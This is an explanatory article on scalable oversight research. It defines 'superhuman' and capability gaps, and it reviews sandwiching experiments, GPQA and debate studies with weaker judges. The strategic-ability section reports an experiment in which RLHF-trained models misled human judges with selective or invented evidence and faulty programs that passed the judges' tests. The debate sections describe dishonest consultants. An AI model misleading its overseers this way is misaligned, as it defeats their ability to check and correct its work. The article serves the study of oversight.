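# What "superhuman" and "weaker overseer" mean in AI alignment experiments

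## What does "superhuman" mean, and why do alignment experiments need a stand-in for it?

AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Its most widely used methods depend on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the behaviour they rate highly more frequent. Many researchers doubt that this will keep working once a model's outputs are too difficult for people to assess. To study the problem early, they run experiments in which a less able judge, the "weaker overseer", supervises a more able system that stands in for a "superhuman" one. Both terms have several meanings, and what an experiment shows depends on which meanings its designers had in mind.

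*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human raters could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, but training would still use their ratings.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Averaging over many raters cancels most random errors but not the flaws that raters share, and a model can learn those flaws from the ratings. Training for approval also concentrates the model's remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, so approval stops being good evidence of correctness.

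Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, but reviewers miss errors in ordinary work too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's output on teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in that output. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They seldom revised their own ratings, even when they had recognised a problem.

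### The basic terms

Suppose a tenant who reads no Japanese uses an AI system to translate a lease. The tenant is the *overseer*, the person or AI system that judges, labels or corrects another system's work. The *capability gap* is the difference between the tenant's command of Japanese and the system's. The tenant will notice a missing page or a garbled sentence, but not that the translation reverses the meaning of a repairs clause. A researcher could measure how well the tenant was doing by using a bilingual lawyer's translation as *ground truth*, the correct answers that experimenters hold back from the overseer and use to score the result.

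The tenant can still look for errors by asking for an explanation of each clause and checking for contradictions, or by having a second AI system search the translation for mistakes. Such a procedure is a method of *scalable oversight* if it is meant to stay reliable as models become more capable than the people supervising them. *Elicitation* is the narrower task of getting a system to use knowledge or skill it already has. For example, the system may be able to translate the repairs clause correctly but still produce a smoother, wrong version.

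Researchers have defined scalable oversight in different ways, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents two of the definitions. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight, which fits an overseer who could judge any single output but has no time to judge them all. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. This definition fits an overseer like the tenant, whom extra time would not help much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the evidence about them comes from experiments.

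Elicitation matters because it makes the overseer's job look more feasible. Burns and colleagues reason that a model able to write complicated code should, intuitively, also know whether the code does what the user wanted. The overseer then only has to draw out what the model already knows. Bowman and colleagues use a similar idea to define their terms. They call a model *capable* of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on a moderate amount of good data, makes it perform well, and *misaligned* on that task if it is capable but performs poorly when someone simply asks. In their example, a large language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal of debunked research and uninformed social media writing. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get only appropriate medical advice from it, without consulting a clinician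 or the medical literature.

### Why experimenters use a stand-in

Testing whether an oversight method works requires comparing its results with the right answers, which may not be available for work that nobody can judge. Burns and colleagues score their experiments against ground truth, but acknowledge that it would be missing for tasks that superhuman models solve and humans cannot evaluate.

Experimenters usually get around this difficulty by weakening the overseer instead of strengthening the model. They choose a task that someone knows the answers to, then give the supervision to a person or model that doesn't. Bowman and colleagues used non-experts as overseers. This design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts who score the result. Burns and colleagues trained large models on small models' labels and looked for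 weak-to-strong generalization, in which the large model does better than its supervisor. In both designs, the researchers can see mistakes that the overseer can't, and those mistakes do no harm outside the lab.

Another reason, given by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, was that no AI system yet broadly exceeded human abilities. That reason has weakened. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes current models as already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to count as human-level across the board. Researchers can increasingly find a superhuman system to supervise, at least for particular tasks, but they often have no ground truth to check it against.

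Experimenters can score superhuman work directly on some tasks. Bowkis and colleagues contrast fuzzy tasks with crisp ones, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree. For example, a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean even if no mathematician could have found it, and the rules of a board game determine who won. But crisp tasks also require the least human judgement, so a method that succeeds on them still has to be tested on work like the million lines of code.

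### Superhuman at what, compared with whom, and under what conditions?

Calling a system superhuman makes a comparison, and the comparison is incomplete until someone states the tasks, the humans and the conditions.

It is easy to read too much into success on one task. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, reached human level or better on the Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing test for lawyers in much of the United States. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that this does not mean GPT-4 can practise law as a human lawyer can. The exam is useful only because people who score well also tend to have the other abilities a lawyer needs, and there is no reason to assume the same of a language model.

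*Evaluating AI Evaluation* lists four groups that a "super-human" system might surpass: the average person, the average expert, every individual human, or humanity's collective ability. The choice was clear in chess, where IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, but it has been much less clear in language research. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) traced the human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks on which the best systems beat "humans" six times. For six of the ten tasks, the human score came from crowdworkers who answered only 100 test items, while the systems took the full test. On another task, the crowdworkers earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Most of the tasks combined several workers' answers by majority vote, so the "human" score was a group's, while one task averaged the scores of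 individuals. Beating these baselines therefore doesn't show that a system would beat a careful and well-paid reader.

Whether a model counts as superhuman can depend on the conditions under which people are tested. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people and 20 AI models the same 960 questions about images. When participants saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they answered 66.9% correctly, and 13 of the 20 models did better. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they answered 81.0% correctly, and only 6 models did better.

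Readers can seldom tell from a published report which kind of human score it contains. Of the 101 benchmark reports that Kang and colleagues reviewed, 52 had no human score and only one stated a time limit. A careful protocol is not necessarily fair, either. On V\*, a benchmark that tests perception of fine detail in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, while participants in Kang and colleagues' study reached 60.6% at best. The two figures come from different question formats and item sets, but the screen may also have contributed to the gap, since a small object in a large picture can be impossible to make out at a fixed size.

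The conditions for comparing AI with humans also include the humans' tools and teamwork. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks developers to state how much time the human participants had and which tools they could use, such as internet access or biological design software. In *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues leave open whether people should have tools and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because the car would replace that driver.

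### Three definitions and one Go program

Definitions of very advanced AI differ on these points. In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that superintelligence might take, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together and suits tasks that divide into parts. A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

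The forms of superhuman ability give different results even on simple jobs. In the guide's example, someone working at ten times the normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Each form would also present an overseer with a different difficulty: too little time to follow the work, too many workers to follow, or reasoning that stays opaque however long the overseer studies it.

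Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which rates a system separately on performance and generality. An "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled human or slightly better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "Expert" system at least the 90th and an "Exceptional" system at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system that is superhuman is an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

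The framework does not specify which tasks make up the general range, or what share of them a system must master. It does separate what a system can do from what its users get out of it. By the framework's estimate, the image generator DALL-E 2 was capable of "Expert" performance but perhaps reached only "Competent" in practice, because most people could not write prompts that brought out its best work. Such failures of elicitation mean that the size of a measured gap depends partly on who is operating the model.

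Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, while an ASI must outperform large groups of experts in virtually every domain of human activity. For comparison, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010. The ASI must reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They fix the date because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard of "human performance" would keep rising. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI on any task by building one and giving it the task.

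| Definition | Tasks | Compared with | Conditions | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's three forms | Broad intellectual work | A typical human mind or, for the collective form, any current cognitive system | Much faster, many intellects together, or better thinking at human speed or above | Too narrow for any of the three |
| "Superhuman" in Morris and colleagues | One task (narrow) or a wide range (general) | Every human | Use of tools left open | Narrow, one level below "Superhuman" |
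| ASI in Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all domains | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Ten years and 2010 technology for the experts; about a tenth of the time for the system | Superhuman in one domain, so not an ASI |

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the world's leading players in 2016 and 2017. It is not one of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, which all describe broad intellects, though within Go its advantage looks like one of quality. According to a remark quoted in *relative ability*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, players thought they were one or two handicap stones short of perfect play before they met AlphaGo, and three or four afterwards.

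Morris and colleagues place AlphaGo at the "Exceptional" level and its successor AlphaZero at "Superhuman", though they note that these placements are approximate. Genewein and colleagues simply call AlphaGo superhuman in its domain. The two papers come from the same company and share two authors, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, so even close colleagues can use the word for different thresholds. The full ASI test would be odd to apply to Go alone, because tens of thousands of experts given ten years and the computers of 2010 might well use them to write a Go program.

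None of these comparison groups is the overseer, the one that matters most for oversight. The *relative ability* entry defines its thresholds against an AI system's own operators. A system is "superhuman" when it always beats them, and "efficient" when their advice no longer improves its results. The entry dates these thresholds in computer chess to 2006 and about 2016. For roughly a decade, people who would have lost every game to a chess program could still make it play better. People can therefore lose to a system and still supervise it usefully, at least for a time. The entry also allows for a program that shocks the masters with its play but occasionally makes moves they can see are wrong. This is a small example of the jagged ability profiles that complicate any single ranking of model and overseer.

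### What a capability gap may consist of

A capability gap can be in task skill, breadth, speed, knowledge or strategic ability, and an experiment that creates one of these gaps does not necessarily create the others.

*Task skill* is how well each party does a particular piece of work. Of the five, only this one accounts for AlphaGo's reputation. *Breadth* is the range of tasks on which the model is ahead. A person overseeing a Go program can consult a Go master, but overseeing a broad system may take specialists in dozens of fields, none of whom can assess the whole system. The split between narrow and general is coarse for this purpose, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses graded levels of generality instead.

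An AI's speed makes oversight difficult even for someone who understands all of its work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes two strains on human supervision: an AI agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or the work may lie outside the reviewer's field. More reviewers or more time would help with the first problem but might not help with the second. Copying widens the gap between how fast AI works and how fast people can review it. Genewein and colleagues note that operators can duplicate a digital system, including its memory, as many times as their hardware allows.

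*Knowledge* is having the relevant facts, such as the medical research in Bowman and colleagues' example. It is easy to confuse with skill, because a lack of either leads to wrong judgements. One way to tell them apart is to show the overseer the missing facts. If that closes the gap, it was an *information gap*; if the overseer still cannot follow the reasoning, the gap is in skill.

*Strategic ability* is skill at anticipating and influencing what the overseer will do. It can grow even when skill at the task does not. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. People then judged the outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After training, the judges approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs and between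 6.0 and 9.4 points more of the answers, depending on which of two rewards was used, but correctness barely changed. Approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points under one of the rewards, and approval of wrong programs rose by 18.3 points.

"Strategic" may be too strong a word for what these models did. Nobody instructed them to mislead, and the result can be explained without assuming that they planned to. Training rewarded outputs that scored well on an imitation of human approval, and the resulting outputs included selective or invented evidence for wrong answers and faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests.

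## What happens when the overseer is a person with less expertise?

The most direct way to get a weaker overseer is to recruit people who know less about a task than the model does. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed that alignment researchers regularly do this with existing models. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, credits Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell with a 2019 forerunner of the idea.

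### Cotra's proposal

Cotra began with the medical example that Bowman and colleagues later borrowed. GPT-3 could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to answer as if it were one of them. Cotra called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it was, or could become, better at a particular task than a sizeable group of people, such as Mechanical Turk workers. This is much less demanding than the "Superhuman" level of Morris and colleagues, which requires a system to outperform everyone.

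Cotra wanted fuzzy tasks, such as giving advice or writing stories, where training has to rely on people's judgement. This excluded some systems that meet the higher standard. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good, but it can be trained on wins and losses alone.

Cotra called the method sandwiching. In one example, people fluent in both English and French first train a model to translate between them, which shows how well it can do under competent supervision. The researchers then look for a way to get equally good translations from the model when its overseers know only one of the languages and perhaps have a dictionary for the other. In other examples, people who cannot code oversee a programming model, or people who know very little physics oversee a model that answers physics questions.

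Other models can explain technical terms to the less expert group or summarise papers for them, and the researchers can divide a hard problem among many people, but the experts are not allowed to help. Cotra agreed with a commenter, John Wentworth, that training should use no data from the experts, since a procedure that relies on experts would be useless once a model surpasses them.

Wentworth expected this condition to be very hard to meet, and compared it to drawing up a contract, where a business owner knows what the deal should achieve and a lawyer knows the law. Wentworth thought the two would usually produce a worse contract than an owner who was also a legal expert, and that centuries of practice had not solved the problem. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that an owner who studied the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert, although this would be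 impractical. Wentworth thought a lack of expertise harms supervision even when the more knowledgeable party is trying to help.

### Does the model have to be better already?

Abram Demski, who also works on AI alignment, objected to the word "narrowly". He argued that if GPT-3 was superhuman at medical advice because it knew more than the average person, it was also superhuman at chemistry, politics and almost anything else people describe in words. It would then be *broadly* superhuman compared with the average person, though much of its ability would be hidden because it imitates ordinary writers.

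Cotra granted that the name was awkward. A model that gives better medical advice than crowdworkers will probably beat them at many other tasks too, but doctors will still give better medical advice than the model, and professional horror writers will still write better horror stories. Cotra also considered "partially superhuman". She kept the word "superhuman" because that quality was the main reason the work felt like practice for supervising future systems.

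Demski then asked why the model had to be superhuman. Perhaps it only needed "information sufficient to do better", and the researchers' job was to extract that information without supplying expertise. Cotra agreed that the model did not already have to outperform its overseers, as long as researchers strongly suspected that it could, but found "information" an awkward description of what a model needs to write a story or solve a programming puzzle. Cotra suggested looking for tasks on which a model does badly mainly because it is misaligned, rather than because it lacks the capability, and Demski preferred that description.

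If the model must already be better than its overseers, researchers can confirm the gap by testing both beforehand. If it only needs the potential to be better, a failure is ambiguous, because the overseers may have failed to draw out the ability or the model may never have had it. The expert-supervised model in Cotra's translation example would resolve the ambiguity by showing what the model can do. Without one, researchers need other evidence of the model's potential.

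### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of the proposal in 2022. They described a full version in which non-experts work with a model until they are convinced that it performs well. Experts then compare it with a model they supervised themselves. If the non-experts failed, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again, until a method works on the first attempt without correction from experts.

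Their own experiment was simpler. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts.

The researchers used two multiple-choice tasks. MMLU questions come largely from practice exams at high-school, university and professional level, and many need specialised knowledge. QuALITY tests comprehension of short stories of about 5,000 words. An educated adult can answer its questions after 15 to 30 minutes of reading, so the researchers gave participants only five minutes per question, while the model had the whole story.

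Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five participants for each task. They answered 100 questions with the help of a chatbot, then 100 different questions alone and without web access. The chatbot had 52 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Participants could ask it anything and could clear the conversation at any time. They rated their confidence in each answer and then saw the correct one.

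Two of the ten people hired as weaker overseers turned out to be stronger than the model, which the researchers learned only by testing them. Working alone, one participant in the MMLU group got 84% of the questions right, while the other four averaged 57%. In the QuALITY group, one scored 89% and the other four averaged 49%. Both high scorers beat the model's best result, so the researchers left them out.

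| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, votes weighted by confidence | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

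The best prompting method had the model write out its reasoning 20 times and answer from the version that an automated scorer rated highest. For MMLU, the prompt also included five sample questions with their answers. The expert figure for MMLU is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score, and the QuALITY figure comes from a team of readers who had no time limit.

The average participant using the model beat the model's best result by about 10 percentage points on both tasks. This gain closed roughly 40% of the gap to the expert estimate on MMLU and 37% on QuALITY.

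The model's lead over its overseers was clear on QuALITY but not on MMLU. When asked directly, it scored the same on MMLU as the average participant working alone. With better prompting it scored eight points higher than that participant, but no better than four people voting. The MMLU result therefore fits the looser definition from Cotra's exchange with Demski. The model was not yet better than its overseers in ordinary use, but it had knowledge that they lacked and could use.

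In their notes, the participants described how they did it. On MMLU, they learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before an answer, so that a confident wrong answer would not sway them. Some asked the model whether each option was true or false, cleared its memory between questions, and looked for contradictions. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and found them in the story. The model usually accepted corrections, which helped when the participant was right but did harm when they were wrong.

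The participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy. On MMLU, access to the model raised average confidence from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. On 84 questions, the four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct. This matters because non-experts in a sandwiching experiment are supposed to end up with *justified* confidence, since nobody will be there to correct them when the method is used in practice.

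Bowman and colleagues did not claim that chatting with a model would be enough to oversee a more capable one, and they gave six reasons for caution:

- The questions had unambiguous answers, and nobody fine-tuned the model on what the participants had got out of it.
- Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they never had to decide for themselves whether their method was reliable. This probably taught them little about the subjects, since accuracy with the model improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.
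- Conversation draws out only what a model will say when asked, and this one may have known more.
- Leaving out the two high scorers made it harder to see cases in which the model was no help.
- Participants sometimes accepted false statements that sounded plausible, because they knew too little to check them. The method was therefore not reliable enough for high-stakes use.
- Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had, to some extent, trained for the task. Oversight will matter most on work that is less like a model's training.

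Later studies also suggest that a person and a model together will not always beat either one alone. *Confirmation bias* notes that the benefits of such teams have varied greatly from task to task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared model-assisted novices with experts and with models working alone. On most of the benchmarks with available data, the best model alone came first, so the novices would have done better by copying its answers. But the assisted novices beat the experts on some benchmarks, and on one set of difficult questions they also beat the models.

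Novices may also fail to elicit a model's full abilities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which access to language models did not help novices complete the main sequence of laboratory tasks, though it did help with cell culture. Few people in either group completed the sequence, which makes the result hard to interpret. One proposed explanation is that participants, who had no expertise to guide their questions, had trouble eliciting abilities that the models show on benchmarks.

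### GPQA and its measured gap

The expert scores in the 2022 experiment were estimates taken from other sources. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues built a test called GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") and measured both experts and non-experts on it. It has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same field tried to answer them. So did skilled people from outside the field, who had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

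The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly and the non-experts 34%, according to a summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Guessing would have scored 25%. The non-experts probably didn't score low for lack of effort, because the researchers offered large bonuses for correct answers.

This gap is more informative than the one on MMLU because GPQA's non-experts could search the web for facts they were missing, while MMLU participants working alone could not look anything up. GPQA's experts still led by 31 points, so much of the gap is probably due to skill rather than information. Missing information may still explain part of it, since a person outside the field may not know which facts to look for.

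Ground truth is also difficult to establish at this level, as the experts' 65% accuracy suggests. Their accuracy rises to 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards, and many of the remaining disagreements may come from flawed or ambiguous questions. The researchers therefore selected GPQA Diamond, a more reliable subset of 198 questions on which the experts agreed with the question's author and most non-experts got the answer wrong.

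Most published model scores are for Diamond, and people often compare them with the wrong human figures. For example, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists Diamond scores next to human scores from the larger collection, 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts. The original participants' scores on Diamond would not be a fair comparison either, because their answers determined which questions went into it.

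OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) provides a better comparison. The company recruited new experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to press coverage quoted by the website Human Progress, even though the questions were chosen because earlier experts had agreed on the answers.

### When the model passes the experts

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA's Diamond subset when the benchmark came out, far below the experts. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored about 78% and became the first model to beat the recruited PhDs. OpenAI cautioned that this meant only that o1 was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD in all respects.

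Both results are now out of date. The highest score that Artificial Analysis lists is 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra. Vals AI, another independent tester, last updated the leaderboard in its *GPQA Diamond* on September 1, 2026. On that leaderboard, 95 of the 138 models score above 70%, roughly the level of the PhDs, and 26 score above 90%. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its overall index in the same month for the same reason.

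On GPQA, experts no longer outperform the model, so they can't serve as the upper layer of the sandwich, and only the answer key remains. Researchers can use the key to check whether a non-expert chose the right option, but not to judge a new question or a model's explanation, as an expert in Cotra's design would. The key may also be wrong where the model's answer differs from it. A score of 96.3% on 198 questions is equivalent to about seven wrong answers, and some of those may be mistakes in the key.

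A very accurate model also makes it hard to tell good oversight from blind trust. A participant in the 2022 experiment who copied the model's direct answers would have scored 57% on MMLU and 59% on QuALITY, so catching its mistakes could have raised the score a lot. Someone who copied GPT-6 Astra's answers on GPQA Diamond would score about 96% without overseeing anything. By Bowman and colleagues' definition, the model has almost no misalignment left to fix on GPQA, because it already does well when simply asked.

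Researchers can make the task harder again by having the model argue for a wrong answer. Bowman and colleagues recommend debate partly for this reason. In a debate, two copies of a model defend opposing answers before a human judge, so even a normally helpful model has to make the best case it can for a false answer. The overseer can then go wrong again, which restores the lower half of the sandwich. The researchers still need the answer key to know which side is false.

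Researchers can also move to tasks where experts still find fault with models' work. When Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA, one of the tests it added was GDP.pdf, in which models answer questions about long professional documents and are graded against 1,275 criteria written by experts. GPT-6 Astra led, meeting every criterion on 33.2% of tasks. Experts can evidently specify requirements that the best models often miss. That does not prove the experts would do better on the tasks themselves, which a sandwiching study would need to check.

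Another option is to choose a task in which the overseer knows something that the model doesn't. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) considers a user who wants software but has too little expertise to specify it fully or verify the result. The model writes the requirements document, and the aim is an outcome close to what expert supervision would achieve. A more capable model does not automatically achieve this, because only the user knows what the software is for.

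Experts may also be able to help when none of them knows the answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking specialists which options are definitely wrong. A cardiologist, for example, might rule out a heart condition without being able to diagnose the patient. Researchers can use these judgements to estimate a model's accuracy and to train it, but the method requires a list of options and specialists who are reliable within their own fields.

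### Which gaps the design creates

Sandwiching with non-experts mainly varies two of the five kinds of capability gap, knowledge and task skill. On MMLU, the gap was largely in knowledge. The model had been trained on more text than the participants had read, but they were often better at reasoning about its output, which helps to explain why the teams did so well. The non-experts in GPQA lacked both knowledge and skill. Participants in timed QuALITY were limited by speed rather than by knowledge or skill in the usual sense, since they could have answered most of the questions with more time to read.

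Overseers in the MMLU experiment could work at their own pace. They had no time limit and took an average of about 11 conversational turns per question, while the model waited for each message. Someone supervising a fast-moving AI agent may not have this advantage.

Breadth varied only slightly. MMLU covers 57 subjects, more than any one person is likely to master, so its expert estimate refers to a committee. But each question was separate, so no participant had to assess a single piece of work that drew on many fields.

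The design did not give the model an advantage in strategic ability either. Its developers had trained it to be helpful, and the experiment did not reward it for persuading participants to accept wrong answers. The participants could cross-examine it, or erase its memory and ask again, so that it answered without access to its earlier answers. Those tactics might work less well against models like those Wen and colleagues trained, which became better at getting wrong answers approved.

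## Can hiding information or limiting time stand in for lower ability?

Researchers can create a weaker overseer by taking a person or model that could do the task and withholding something it needs, usually the source text or the time to read it. This design is cheap, and ground truth is easy to establish because people who read the text at leisure can agree on the answers. But the overseer is as able as before, so a higher score with an oversight method doesn't show whether the method can make up for lower ability or only for what the researchers withheld.

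### A story that only the debaters can read

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems, assuming that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with people in every role. Twelve of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team.

Two debaters read a science-fiction story from QuALITY, the reading test Bowman and colleagues had used, and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, which averaged about 28,000 characters. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew those words came from the story. The judge could question the debaters, gave a probability for each answer, and decided when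 to end the debate.

The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right and the rater has nobody else to ask. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest expert, whereas in a debate the opponent would have had reason to quote it.

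In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the experts. Their main debater, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, produced 16 versions of each argument, and their software kept the most persuasive. The judges were 21 trained people and several language models. The researchers also reported how well judges do with only the question and with the whole story, which shows how large the initial gap was.

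| Judges and experts | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people judging people | about 50% (chance) | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues: people judging GPT-4 | about 50% (chance) | 80% | 78% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues: people judging models | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Khan and colleagues: models judging models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

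In Khan and colleagues' study, people who judged the best debaters without seeing the story scored almost as well as people who had read it. Using more skilled debaters and consultants also seems to make debate work better but consultancy work worse. Michael and colleagues saw this when they replaced GPT-4 with people, and Khan and colleagues saw it when they made their models more persuasive.

These are large effects, but Khan and colleagues state that their strong and weak parties differed only in access to information. GPT-4-Turbo served as both judge and debater, so in some trials the "weaker" overseer was the same model without the story. The method also depended on verified quotations, because without them a dishonest debater could have made up a different plot and the judge would have had no way to tell.

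A judge with unlimited patience could eventually get the debaters to quote the entire story, which would remove the information gap. Michael and colleagues therefore deducted a small amount from the judge's score for each extra round. The average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story, and the debaters had found the few sentences that mattered. Finding those sentences is useful, but it is different from helping a judge follow reasoning that is too difficult for them.

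### The same method with nothing hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, considered it artificial to hide a text from the judge. They expected superhuman systems to differ from people in reasoning, creativity and knowledge as well as in access to documents, so they tested debate both with and without a hidden text.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debaters and consultants for nine sets of questions. Three sets came with an article that the judge could not read. In the other six, the judge and debaters saw the same material, such as mathematics problems, logic puzzles or questions about images. GPQA, a graduate-level science test, appeared in both groups. In the hidden-text version, the debaters also had a specialist's explanation of the correct answer.

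The judges were four models of different strengths. The table shows how each did after a debate, compared with answering alone. It leaves out the image questions. Only the strongest judge could attempt those, and debate made no significant difference on them.

| Judge | Article hidden from judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
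| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Debate clearly helped the two judges in between when there was a hidden article, but helped little or not at all otherwise.

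The two kinds of gap therefore gave different results. The difference is easy to miss because debate beat consultancy on both kinds of text question. Consultancy is easier to beat than a judge who answers alone, because the consultant is wrong half of the time.

The judges' mistakes suggest why. The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong side, and in 11 of them the cause was a logical error by the judge. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, so the judge had the information it needed but could not use it. On the hidden-text questions, giving judges the article was an easier remedy than debate, and every judge did best that way.

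The comparison is imperfect because the two groups mostly contained different questions, and because judges already knew some of the answers when nothing was hidden, which left less room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that ordinary training prepares models better for answering questions than for judging debates.

### Later debate experiments

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) narrows down when debate helps with a gap in skill, using code and logic tasks in which one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. The criticism helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. In two pairings of models that did not meet these conditions, debate had no effect, and judges did much less checking of their own after seeing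 a critique. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

The best format may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. For one pair of models, the cooperative procedure improved on debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge, but it did slightly worse than debate when the judge was either of two stronger models. A weak judge may find it easier to check a line of reasoning that both models agree on than to decide which side of a sophisticated argument is right.

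*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with human judges and no hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic, whereas Michael and colleagues' judges had almost always begun undecided. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy did not improve accuracy.

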